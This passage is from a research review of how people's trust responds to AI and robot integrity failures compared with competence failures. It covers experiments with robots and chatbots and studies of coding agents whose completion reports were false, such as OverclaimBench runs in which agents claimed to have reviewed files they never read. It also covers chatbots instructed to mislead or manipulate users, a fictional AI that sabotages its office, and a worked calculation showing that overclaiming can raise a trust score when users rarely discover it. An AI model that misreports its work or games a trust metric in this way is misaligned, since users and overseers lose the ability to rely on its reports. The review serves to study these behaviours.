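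The promise may explain why perceived integrity fell in every group. A runner that crashed into buildings also sent back less money than a banker had been counting on. If it had made the same promise as the others, it had also broken its word, and the banker could excuse it only by treating the bad run as an accident. The comparison would then be between broken promises with and without an excuse. A developer could consider a similar excuse for a coding agent that promises to rename all 15 files and misses one.

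Alarcon and colleagues also warn that their sample was too small. With three kinds of violation and two kinds of partner, each combination had only about seven people, so the study could have missed a fairly large penalty for integrity violations. Participants' views of the human and robot runners didn't differ reliably, but after the violations they risked more money with the robot than with the human.

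Participants thought the robot had less integrity than the human when it played badly, but more when it broke its promise. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot to perform without errors and may not think it capable of betrayal. That would make the gap in perceived integrity between mistakes and dishonesty smaller for robots than for humans, because robots' mistakes would look worse and their dishonesty less bad. The researchers urge caution about this result. A robot that keeps money for itself may also have puzzled participants who couldn't see what it would spend the money on.

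### A taxi assistant that put customers first

Quinn's (2018) master's thesis, *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, also found little overall difference. Students played ride-sharing drivers and chose their fares with help from an automated assistant called TED. They completed two blocks of 200 trials, and TED failed 40 times in each block. In one block, TED's messages blamed the lost fares on errors, such as failing to detect a traffic jam. In the other, the messages said that TED had sent the customer to a different driver. TED then apologised to some participants and denied fault to others.

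Among the 65 participants whose data Quinn analysed, trust averaged 68.2 out of 100 after the errors and 66.6 after TED had given fares away. When TED apologised, trust was 69.7 after errors and 61.6 after it had favoured another driver, a reliable difference of eight points. When it denied fault, trust was 66.8 after errors and 71.2 after favouritism, a difference that could be due to chance. These results partly match the accountant's interviews, in which an apology helped after a mistake but confirmed suspicions of deliberate wrongdoing.

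Quinn called the lost fares in the second block integrity failures, but participants may not have agreed. He asked 20 of them to rate TED's integrity, and their ratings averaged 4.33 out of 7 after it made errors and 4.28 after it favoured another driver. TED's choices were easy to defend, because it gave a customer who wanted a safe driver one with a better safety record, or sent a bigger car to a customer who needed more seats. In its denials, it added that the company had required this. The driver lost money because TED was openly doing its job for somebody else, so the study is better evidence about conflicting priorities than about dishonesty.

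### An explosion with two explanations

The simulated military missions run by Kox and colleagues also involved conflicting priorities. Each of the 44 participants, mostly Dutch undergraduates, completed two missions, and in both an explosive went off a few metres ahead. Their human or robot guide then blamed a weak sensor in one mission and its own choice of the quickest route in the other. Participants rated the guide before the explosion, after it, and after this explanation. The averages below are on a five-point scale and combine the human and robot guides.

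| Explanation and rating | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The guide's perceived integrity fell by almost a full point before anyone explained the failure. It recovered almost fully when the guide admitted an error, but when the guide admitted it had acted on purpose, integrity stayed low and perceived benevolence fell further. People may therefore think less of a machine's character after a failure until they learn the cause. If the same is true of coding agents, a developer who finds an unchanged file that the agent never mentioned could doubt its integrity even though it told her nothing false.

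Admitting the error didn't make the guide seem less able, even though it had confirmed that its equipment was inadequate. Some participants distinguished the guide from its sensor, even when the guide was a robot with the sensor built in. A developer could likewise distinguish an agent from a faulty search tool. Kox and colleagues also point out that the guide acknowledged its failure, which may have made the explanation work like an apology.

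The guide gave an explanation in every mission, so part of the recovery could have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. That can't account for the difference between the two explanations. The two guides differed less in how willing people were to use them again than in how people rated their integrity. Participants liked the guide that had made an error more than the one that had made a choice. They were also more willing to take it on another mission, with an average rating of about 3.0 compared with 2.5, but that difference wasn't reliable.

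### Why the results disagree

| Study | Who gained from the integrity violation | How people learned the cause | Integrity ratings compared with a competence violation | Willingness to rely on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy | The robot | From the scores | Much lower | Lower |
| Alarcon and colleagues | The runner | By watching the run and receiving the money | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
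| Quinn | The company and its customers | From the assistant's messages | Almost the same | Not reliably different, by users' own account |
| Kox and colleagues | The mission | From the guide's explanation | Lower | No reliable difference in intention |

Visible self-interest probably matters. Pepper's own score went up by exactly the coins it withheld, which made its behavior hard to see as innocent. TED gained nothing, and participants hardly changed their opinion of its integrity. But self-interest can't be necessary, because the military guide gained nothing either, and its choice was still judged more harshly than an error. The guide and Pepper both knowingly put something ahead of a partner they were supposed to be helping. TED did that too, but for customers whom the driver was also there to serve.

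Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. A single trust score can hide an integrity penalty, as it did in Nagy's replication, where participants gave the selfish robot credit for finding coins. Quinn also relied on one trust question for his main result. A developer who catches an agent in a false report might think it programs well but not believe its summaries, and "moderate trust" would describe neither opinion. Researchers would learn more by asking about the work and the report separately.

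The number and timing of the measurements also matter. In the study by Alarcon and colleagues, only two loans followed the first bad round. Nagy observed three decisions after the first violation, and the gap in coin-keeping was 22 percentage points in the first decision and about 40 in the other two. Quinn asked about trust only after 200 trials and 40 failures, and by then a machine that kept making mistakes may have looked as bad as one with the wrong priorities. Pepper's performance ratings converged in this way within four rounds, but its honesty ratings did not.

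These experiments provide little evidence on whether an integrity violation keeps trust down for longer, because Pepper never went back to sharing its coins and TED kept failing to the end. The slower recovery was visible in the money game because participants saw several rounds of fair play after the lies. A robot version would need Pepper to find coins and share them again for perhaps five or six rounds.

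### A selfish act is not a false report

A robot that collects pink triangles takes points from its team, but it doesn't claim to have found gold stars. The player learns what the robot did from the game, which always shows the correct score. The penalty for selfishness in these games may therefore have nothing to do with lying. It might apply to a coding agent that deleted a failing test so that its work would pass, whether or not it reported the deletion, but not necessarily to an agent that did its best on 15 files, missed one and reported that all 15 were done.

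A robot can also be selfish and candid about it. In one explanation, Pepper said that it had found a lot of coins and wanted to keep them. Participants who heard explanations like this gave it a moral trust rating of 2.80, compared with 2.45 for those who heard it deny what it had done. The difference is small and could be due to chance, and both ratings were low, so honesty about the selfish act did little to make up for it.

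The search game could be adapted to test false reports directly. Suppose the robot always picks up a red circle, which gains the robot nothing, and sends the player a message before she decides whether to accept its result. In one version it reports the loss of 100 points, in another it doesn't report a result, and in a third it reports a gain of 100. The game then reveals the true score. Since the robot's mistake is the same in every version, later differences in how often players accept its results would show the effect of the message.

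Players who believe the false report will accept the result and lose 100 points, while those who hear the truth can discard it and lose nothing. The researchers would have to deduct the same points from everyone in the rounds with a false or candid message, and let players' decisions count only afterwards. Otherwise the study would share a weakness of the money game, in which deceived players also lost more money.

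Trivedi and colleagues planned a future version of their game in which the player and the robot would chat while they searched, telling each other which areas they had covered and which targets they had collected. The robot would sometimes mislead the player. A robot that reported an unsearched room as clear would be making a false success claim in the full sense. To isolate the integrity penalty, the experiment would also need a robot that missed the same room and admitted it.

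## Chatbot errors that are admitted, exposed or never noticed

In most of the robot experiments, a score or a display soon showed people what the robot had done. People who ask a chatbot for advice often have no such check. The chatbot may correct its own error, somebody else may expose it, or the user may never find out. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover all three outcomes, but their chatbots gave wrong facts or bad advice rather than misreporting their own work.

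### A false fact about spinach

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, kept a chatbot's error the same and varied who corrected it. They recruited 120 people online to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. After some small talk, Drew falsely claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim and chatted a little longer. A third then learned of the error from Drew, a third from a second chatbot named Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

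| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount, but participants trusted Drew 0.8 points more when it had corrected itself. The statistical tests cover 102 people, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

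This is close to a version of the 15-file example in which the agent falsely reports success, then corrects itself before the developer notices. Drew made the same kind of false statement in every group, and nobody had time to act on it. The gap between the groups must therefore come from how people learned of the error, which also differs between an admitted failure and a discovered overclaim.

The comparison is less close in other ways. Drew repeated a common myth, which a person could easily do in good faith, but a coding agent that reports on 15 files usually has a log of what it did. Participants who saw an outside correction were also told about the error, whereas the developer discovers it herself when she traces a crash.

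Drew's correction also included more than an admission. Whether the correction came from Drew or another source, it asked for the participant's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the participant to reflect. Drew had this chance to look well informed only when it corrected itself, which may explain why it was also rated as more expert in that case. In the accountant's interviews, by contrast, admitting a mistake made the candidate seem more honest but no more competent.

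Sen and Lee didn't ask participants to rate Drew's trustworthiness before the error, and every group saw a correction, so their data don't establish their conclusion that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, or self-correction may have raised it above its starting level. One participant reported losing no trust after Drew corrected itself, while others said theirs had not fully returned.

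Participants' comments suggest that who corrects an error can affect whether people think Drew lied or made a mistake. One participant who heard Drew correct itself thought it had believed its own statement and had been willing to check. Another, who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry, decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". Drew had made the same friendly small talk in both cases. Sen and Lee don't count how many people suspected a lie, so the comments show only that some users take an ordinary factual error for a lie.

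Rapport may have made Drew's own correction more persuasive. Among people who heard Drew correct itself, those who felt they had told it more about themselves also changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero when Dr. Kerry or the web page gave the correction. The result for Drew rests on about 33 people, and those who open up to a chatbot may simply pay more attention to what it says. It also concerns belief in the correction, so it doesn't show that rapport protects a chatbot's reputation after an error. The participant who suspected a lie took Drew's friendliness as evidence against it.

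The kind of error may also matter. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of users' reactions to chatbot apologies, 17.5% of responses to hallucinations (plausible inventions) expressed a loss of trust, compared with 9.2% of responses to factual errors. A false success report resembles a hallucination because both describe something that doesn't exist. But about 20% of responses to hallucinations accepted that AI can make mistakes, so not all users treat an invention as a betrayal.

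### Advisers that were wrong every time

An error can continue indefinitely if nobody points it out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an adviser that keeps making errors. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer.

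In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted the model's answer, by its earlier record and by whether they had seen the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Correct answers shown | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
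|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants, all students. The third had 420; about half talked with the model and the rest saw only a one-line hint. Participants who saw the correct answers learned to rely less on a bad adviser, while those who didn't relied on it as much as on a perfect one. The 48% for the consistently wrong model is higher than the 38% for the consistently right one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

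Experiment 3 also shows that a good track record can lead people to accept wrong advice. Participants' last answer was correct, and they were on average 95% sure of it. The model then argued for the wrong answer, and 67% of those who had seen it give correct advice four times changed their minds. Similarly, a coding agent's long record of accurate reports might make a developer less likely to check every file.

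People started relying on the model before they had seen how accurate it was. In the fourth experiment, 263 participants took advice from either GPT-5 or another person, and saw the correct answers. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% adopted the model's answer and 50% adopted the person's. By the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, these figures were 51% and 45%. Known errors therefore seem to have reduced trust in the machine more than trust in the person, but people also trusted the machine more to begin with. The human advisers often argued badly even for correct answers, so a good record may have done little to raise trust in them.

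Participants who never saw the correct answers still found arguments for false answers less convincing. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the model changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. They also rated the consistently wrong model as more deceptive at the end, but this suspicion did not reduce their reliance on it in the final conversation.

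Participants saw the correct answers but still couldn't tell why the adviser had been wrong. In the first experiment, they rated, out of seven, how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were accidental errors, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. The consistently wrong model averaged 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instructions to mislead, while the consistently right one averaged 4.3 and 4.2. People suspected both causes about equally, and suspected both more as the model's record worsened. In fact, the model was following instructions.

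Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues suspected both a fault and an instruction to mislead, whereas people in the driving simulation seemed to assume a fault until the assistant admitted lying. Jones and colleagues had told participants on the consent form that the study involved some deception, which may have made an instruction to mislead seem more likely. Because participants suspected both causes, the study can't show whether reliance fell because of an integrity violation or a competence violation.

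A few pilot interviews in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) show how much noticing an error matters to users' trust. Participants carried out computer security tasks with a chatbot that sometimes gave bad advice. One caught it giving wrong advice about passwords after it had already given poor directions, and described trust in it as "shattered". Another didn't notice that its antivirus advice was inaccurate, followed it and appreciated the straight answer, explaining that they were not an expert.

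Jones and colleagues' transcripts might also contain something close to an admitted failure. In about 4% of conversations, the model abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend, nearly always because that answer was false. The researchers have published the transcripts, so others could check whether participants relied on the model more after such a concession. They would need to account for whether participants had initially agreed with the model. When defending a false answer, it conceded in 11% of conversations with people who had initially disagreed with it, compared with 2.6% for people who had agreed. Those who disagreed may have been harder to persuade anyway.

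A developer's situation falls between the two conditions. A crash can eventually reveal that the file is unchanged, much as the researchers revealed the correct answers. If the program never uses that setting, the false report can go unnoticed for years.

### Hearing afterwards about a hidden aim

If users learn the truth, it may be long after they accepted what the machine told them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, recorded opinions before and after such a discovery. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that aim. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards risky investments.

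An interface called DISARM labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics for 238 of the participants, starting after the chatbot's third reply. The other 250 had the same kind of conversation without labels and rated the advice. The researchers then told them what the chatbot had been trying to do, and they rated the advice again. The table gives their average agreement with each statement, out of seven. They first rated the statements about AI assistants in general before the conversation, and those about the advice after it.

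| Statement | Before learning of the manipulation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 |
| The advice could help | 4.74 | 4.09 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 |
| AI assistants are generally honest about their aims | 5.03 | 4.52 |
| AI assistants generally give useful, competent advice | 5.26 | 5.04 |

Deliberate manipulation is about as clear an integrity violation as a chatbot can commit, and the researchers made clear that it had happened. Even so, people's intention to act on the advice fell by only 0.6 points, while their rating of its accuracy fell by 1.0. Some may have thought they could use the good parts and ignore the rest, since the statement referred only to acting on "some" of the advice. They were also reporting an intention, with no money or work at stake.

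The labels affected opinions of the chatbot's character more than opinions of its skill. Before the researchers explained the chatbot's aim, people who had seen the labels rated it 2.81 for being ethical, compared with 4.59 among those who hadn't. For being capable, the ratings were 4.09 and 5.09. People can therefore think much less of a chatbot's ethics and still consider it fairly capable, as they did with Pepper after it kept its coins.

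Learning about the manipulation late led to milder judgments than learning about it early. After the researchers told everyone the truth, people who had seen no labels rated the advice as more accurate than people who had seen them (3.93 against 3.15) and were more inclined to act on it (3.63 against 2.81). One explanation is that the chatbot had already persuaded them. Their beliefs had moved 15.3 points towards its conclusion on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw the labels, and someone who has come to agree with advice has a reason to call it accurate. They had also rated the same advice a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. Another possible reason is that the labels had identified specific sentences as manipulative. Nobody had yet lost money or work by following the advice, and such losses might have made people who learned the truth late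 judge it more harshly.

Smith and colleagues were testing a protective interface, so they had no reason to include a chatbot that gave equally bad advice by mistake. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of each fall in the table was a reaction to bad advice and how much was a reaction to manipulation. The researchers also explained to participants why the advice was bad, so participants didn't have to work that out themselves.

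### Lower opinions of other machines

One manipulative chatbot lowered people's opinion of AI assistants in general. Ratings of the assistants' honesty fell by 0.5 points among people who had seen no labels and by about 0.6 among those who had. Ratings for useful, competent advice fell by 0.2 and 0.4 points respectively. Similarly, Gawn and Innes found that being lied to by one player reduced trust in others.

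In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) compared this kind of spillover for machines and for people. Participants read about an assistant, either human or AI, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which harms its colleagues. In the other, it installs ordinary software and does its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

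In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage raised this rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human personal assistants in general. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. They rated AIs at 3.61 after reading about an AI saboteur, compared with 2.51 after the ordinary story. They rated humans at 4.15 after reading about a human saboteur, almost the same as the 4.05 after the ordinary story.

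Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Participants also know many humans, so one more story about a bad one shouldn't change their view of humans in general by much. As participants gain experience of different AI systems, they may generalise less from each one.

The sabotage story is relevant to overclaiming because the assistant wants a false excuse for unfinished work. But the story makes the assistant's motive explicit, and the alternative is an assistant that doesn't fail at all. The experiments also measured moral judgments, not willingness to rely on the next system.

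Errors that involve no dishonesty can also make people distrust other algorithms. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's failure affected opinions of other algorithms more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites another study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. It is still unknown whether a false claim of success, once discovered, spreads more distrust than an admitted failure.

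### When overclaiming raises the average score

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why it matters how many false reports users discover. Suppose an admitted failure costs an agent one unit of trust, a discovered overclaim costs three, and an overclaim that nobody notices costs nothing. If users discover a share *p* of overclaims, the average overclaim costs

3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*.

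The average penalty for an overclaim is smaller than the one-unit penalty for an admission whenever *p* is below one third. If users discover one overclaim in five, for example, the average is 0.6 units. A system scored on user trust would then score higher by overclaiming than by admitting failure, even though users judge each overclaim they discover three times as harshly as an admission.

More generally, the break-even share is the penalty for an admission divided by the penalty for a discovered overclaim. If users discover only one overclaim in ten, the penalty for a discovered one must be more than ten times the penalty for an admission for honesty to be the better strategy. False reports can be hard for users to notice, so even a large integrity penalty may be too small to remove the advantage of overclaiming.

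Of the three figures, the zero for unnoticed overclaims has the best support. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, errors that participants had no means of confirming did not reduce later reliance. Unnoticed overclaims may even increase trust, because a user who believes a false report counts it as another success. If each believed report adds half a unit of trust, the average loss of trust from an overclaim becomes 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), and the break-even share rises from 33% to 43%. If candour instead restores half the trust lost by admitting a failure, the break-even share falls from 33% to 17%.

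Sen and Lee didn't collect a trustworthiness rating for Drew before the error, so their results fit a ratio of three to one only under an assumption about what that rating would have been. If it would have been 6.0, self-correction lowered it by about 0.4 points and correction from outside by about 1.2. If it would have been 5.5, self-correction didn't lower it at all, and hiding the error could not have led to a higher rating. In either case, Drew's error was a false fact, so the ratio for false success reports could be quite different.

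The break-even share can also change if distrust spreads to other companies' agents. Suppose those agents bear one of the three units lost after a discovered overclaim, while an agent that admits a failure bears the whole loss itself. The overclaiming agent then loses only two units, and the break-even share rises from one third to one half. If admitted failures spread distrust in the same proportion, the share stays at one third.

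The calculation so far treats each failure separately, but users who catch one false report may start checking. Suppose an agent fails ten times and claims success each time. The user has a 20% chance of noticing each overclaim until she catches one, after which she checks everything. She misses an overclaim only if she has noticed neither it nor any earlier one, so the chance of missing the *k*th is 0.8 to the power *k*, and she discovers an average of 6.4 of the ten. The average total penalty for overclaiming every time is now 19.3 units, compared with 10 for admitting every failure.

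An agent that switches to admitting its failures as soon as the user catches it does better than either, with an average penalty of 8.2 units. This assumes that the user still penalizes an admission by only one unit after catching the agent, though she may penalize it more. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants who saw the correct answers became warier. When the consistently wrong model disagreed with them, the share who adopted its answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Participants who saw no correct answers showed no such decline.

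A score based on trust also omits the harm to the user. In this example, the agent receives no penalty for an unnoticed overclaim, but the unchanged file can still crash the program. If whoever scores the agent compares its reports with its logs, they can penalize a false report even if the user never finds the file. If they catch every overclaim this way, the average penalty for overclaiming is the full three units, and admitting the failure brings a smaller penalty.

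## Coding agents whose completion reports proved false

Comparing agents' reports with their logs also shows how often agents overclaim, and Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, for this purpose. They gave coding agents five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Every model could process all the files for a job at once, so no agent had to skip any. The researchers measured coverage leniently, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file.

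The study covered 12 models in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The table shows the overall figures and those for four of the models.

| Model | Runs that missed files | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review falsely claimed |
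|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs that missed files. When Claude Opus 5 missed files, it always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a full review. Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap and seldom claimed a full review. If users penalize a false statement more than silence, Claude Opus 5 would lose more trust than Grok-4.6 for each undisclosed gap they discover, although it also admits more of its gaps.

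A user who runs into a defect that the review should have caught has only weak evidence that the report was false. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed more of the planted defects, but even those that had covered every file missed 32.4%. Without opening the log, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the file or read it and overlooked the defect.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to hand parts of the review to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but the reports on incomplete reviews weren't much more candid, and 50.3% still included a false claim of full coverage. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose demanding jobs after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

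Newer models still have this problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the company's finding that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two tests, and adding instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. Leaving out an obstacle is closer to a silent failure than to an overclaim, and OpenAI measured the models' behaviour, not users' reactions to it.

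### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work rather than a benchmark, using SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to log them publicly. They took at most one report from each of 500 random sessions and compared 435 of these reports with the agent's own records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim and 100 had two or more.

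Yang and colleagues include wrong totals and unproven explanations of bugs among these claims, though neither is a false report of success. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. That share may differ in the random sample, since users may be quicker to challenge a false claim that something is fixed than a doubtful explanation.

Users seem to leave many unfaithful reports unchallenged. The random sample included at most one report from each session, yet it contained 32 unfaithful reports per 100 sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already searched the same collection for complaints about agents. They recorded 1,221 complaints about inaccurate reports across its 5,785 sessions, or about 21 per 100. Users therefore challenged at most about two thirds of the unfaithful reports,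 and probably far fewer, because a long session can contain many reports.

This estimate is rough, because the two teams counted different things in different ways. It also leaves out users who noticed a false report but didn't mention it. In the earlier invented example, an agent lost less trust by overclaiming than by admitting failure if users discovered fewer than a third of its overclaims. The records don't show whether the actual share is above or below a third.

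### "Done" in the wrong repository

Yang and colleagues studied users' reactions in 297 of the 1,221 complaints, those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then conceded that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. The concession is good evidence that the claim was flawed. But the selection excludes cases in which the agent stood by its claim, the user fixed the problem without comment, or the user never noticed it. Because the agent conceded in all 297 cases, the study can't show whether users react worse to a denial, as they did in some of the robot experiments.

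In the pull request case described earlier, an agent reported "Done" after pushing the code to the wrong repository. A contributor had opened the pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the repository, but the agent had pushed to the main one. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts (edits that clash with other changes to the same code) and questioned the report. The agent checked the settings and pushed again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. It eventually worked out that the pull request drew its code from the fork, pushed the merged code there, and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

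The false report probably did little damage here, because the user could see the problem on the pull request page and the agent was still available to fix it. A developer who found an unchanged file after another week of work would have lost more. The user also had little reason to suspect a lie. The agent's second push failed too, which suggests it hadn't identified where the code had to go.

Other agents in the collection similarly did real work but made claims that the work didn't support. One reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version, which was still running. Another tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

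Only 13 of the 339 challenged claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. The false claims in OverclaimBench are of this kind, since the agent says it reviewed files it never opened. A user who discovered such a claim might see it as more like a lie, because the agent's log records which files it opened, while people can disagree about whether a fix works. But users can't easily discover these claims, because an unread file leaves no visible sign, unlike a plugin that hangs.

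### Effort and dissatisfaction after a challenge

Yang and colleagues followed the conversation from the faulty report to the last exchange that dealt with it.

| Measure | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.80 |
| Recorded time in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

A typical case took three messages from the user and under six minutes, though a few long cases pull the averages up. The minutes cover the agent's responses and tool runs, but not the time people spent reading, checking or typing before their next message.

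Not all of this effort resulted from the false report, either. In the pull request case, somebody would have had to push the code to the fork even if the agent had admitted that it hadn't managed to. Another user asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" after an agent miscounted the items on a to-do list. The agent recounted, found ten, and had to correct the figure in a project file through another pull request. In that case the agent had already created the new items properly, so nearly all of the extra work came from the false figure.

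The researchers also looked for emotion in 849 of the users' messages. A language model read each message along with the three before it and assigned it to one of seven categories, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They did the same for 849 messages picked at random from other sessions. The row for first challenges comes from subtracting the other messages from the total.

| Messages | Number | Dissatisfied |
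|---|---|---|
| All messages in the cases | 849 | 40.28% |
| First challenges | 188 | 73.9% |
| All other messages in the cases | 661 | 30.71% |
| Comparison messages | 849 | 17.90% |

Yang and colleagues selected the cases because a user had objected, and objections tend to sound dissatisfied. The 22-point gap between 40.28% and 17.90% is therefore partly a result of the selection, and it shrinks to about 13 points without the first challenges. About a quarter of the first challenges to a false report didn't sound dissatisfied. Abuse was rare, at 0.94% of messages in the cases and 0.35% of the comparison messages.

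### What could explain the remaining gap

The 13 points aren't evidence of an integrity penalty, because the comparison messages come from all kinds of sessions, including those where the user is requesting a new feature or the work is going well, rather than only from sessions where the agent had admitted a failure. Yang and colleagues didn't match the messages to the cases by the state of the task, and they acknowledge that software failure itself can make users dissatisfied.

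An invented example shows how broken software alone could produce the gap. Suppose that 30% of messages about broken work sound dissatisfied, whether or not the agent reported it honestly, and that 14.9% of other messages do. If a fifth of the comparison messages are about broken work, the share of dissatisfied ones is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 14.9% = 17.9%.

This matches the comparison figure. The users in this example don't mind the false reports at all, but if nearly all the messages in the false-report cases are about broken work, about 30% of them will still be dissatisfied. That is close to the 30.71% that Yang and colleagues found.

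Some of the real messages fit this explanation. After an agent reported changes to fix a display error, one user rebuilt the program and wrote that it was "broken still". Another reported that a repair was "still failing in CI", the automated checks that run on each change. Both users were dissatisfied, but neither mentioned the agent's honesty. They could have written the same words if the agent had admitted that the repair might not work.

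Dissatisfaction also differs from distrust. The user whose checks kept failing was unhappy with the result but still willing to rely on the agent, and offered to move the session to a Windows machine so that it could investigate the fault there. Another user might stay polite and quietly start checking every file. Counting dissatisfied messages would wrongly suggest that the first user had lost more trust.

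Yang and colleagues also didn't follow users into later sessions, so their results can't show how long any distrust lasts. For example, the study wouldn't record whether the user with the misdirected pull request checked the page after every later "Done". One angry user can also contribute several messages to the count, so the 849 messages aren't 849 independent reactions.

Researchers could use the same logs to make a fairer comparison. They could find sessions in which an agent admitted, before the user noticed, that part of the work was missing, and compare the users' next messages with those sent after users discovered an overclaim. They would have to match the sessions by how much work was still broken and how long the user had gone without knowing. Even then, agents may admit failure more often on harder jobs, as they did in OverclaimBench. Yang and colleagues propose writing three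 reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. They intend the reports for testing automated graders, but an experimenter could show them to developers instead.

### Complaints across 20,574 sessions

Yang and colleagues drew their cases from the broader record compiled by Tang and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. Tang and colleagues combined SWE-chat with another public collection, totaling 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model searched each session for breakdowns between the developer and the agent, counting only those in which the developer corrected the agent or objected. After a second pass removed reported breakdowns that the conversation didn't support, 16,118 episodes remained, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

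Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, behind only violations of a developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could belong to several categories, and 27.56% of the inaccurate reports also involved a broken constraint. In those, the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set when it plainly hadn't. Such a report may look more like disregard for the developer than a simple miscount does.

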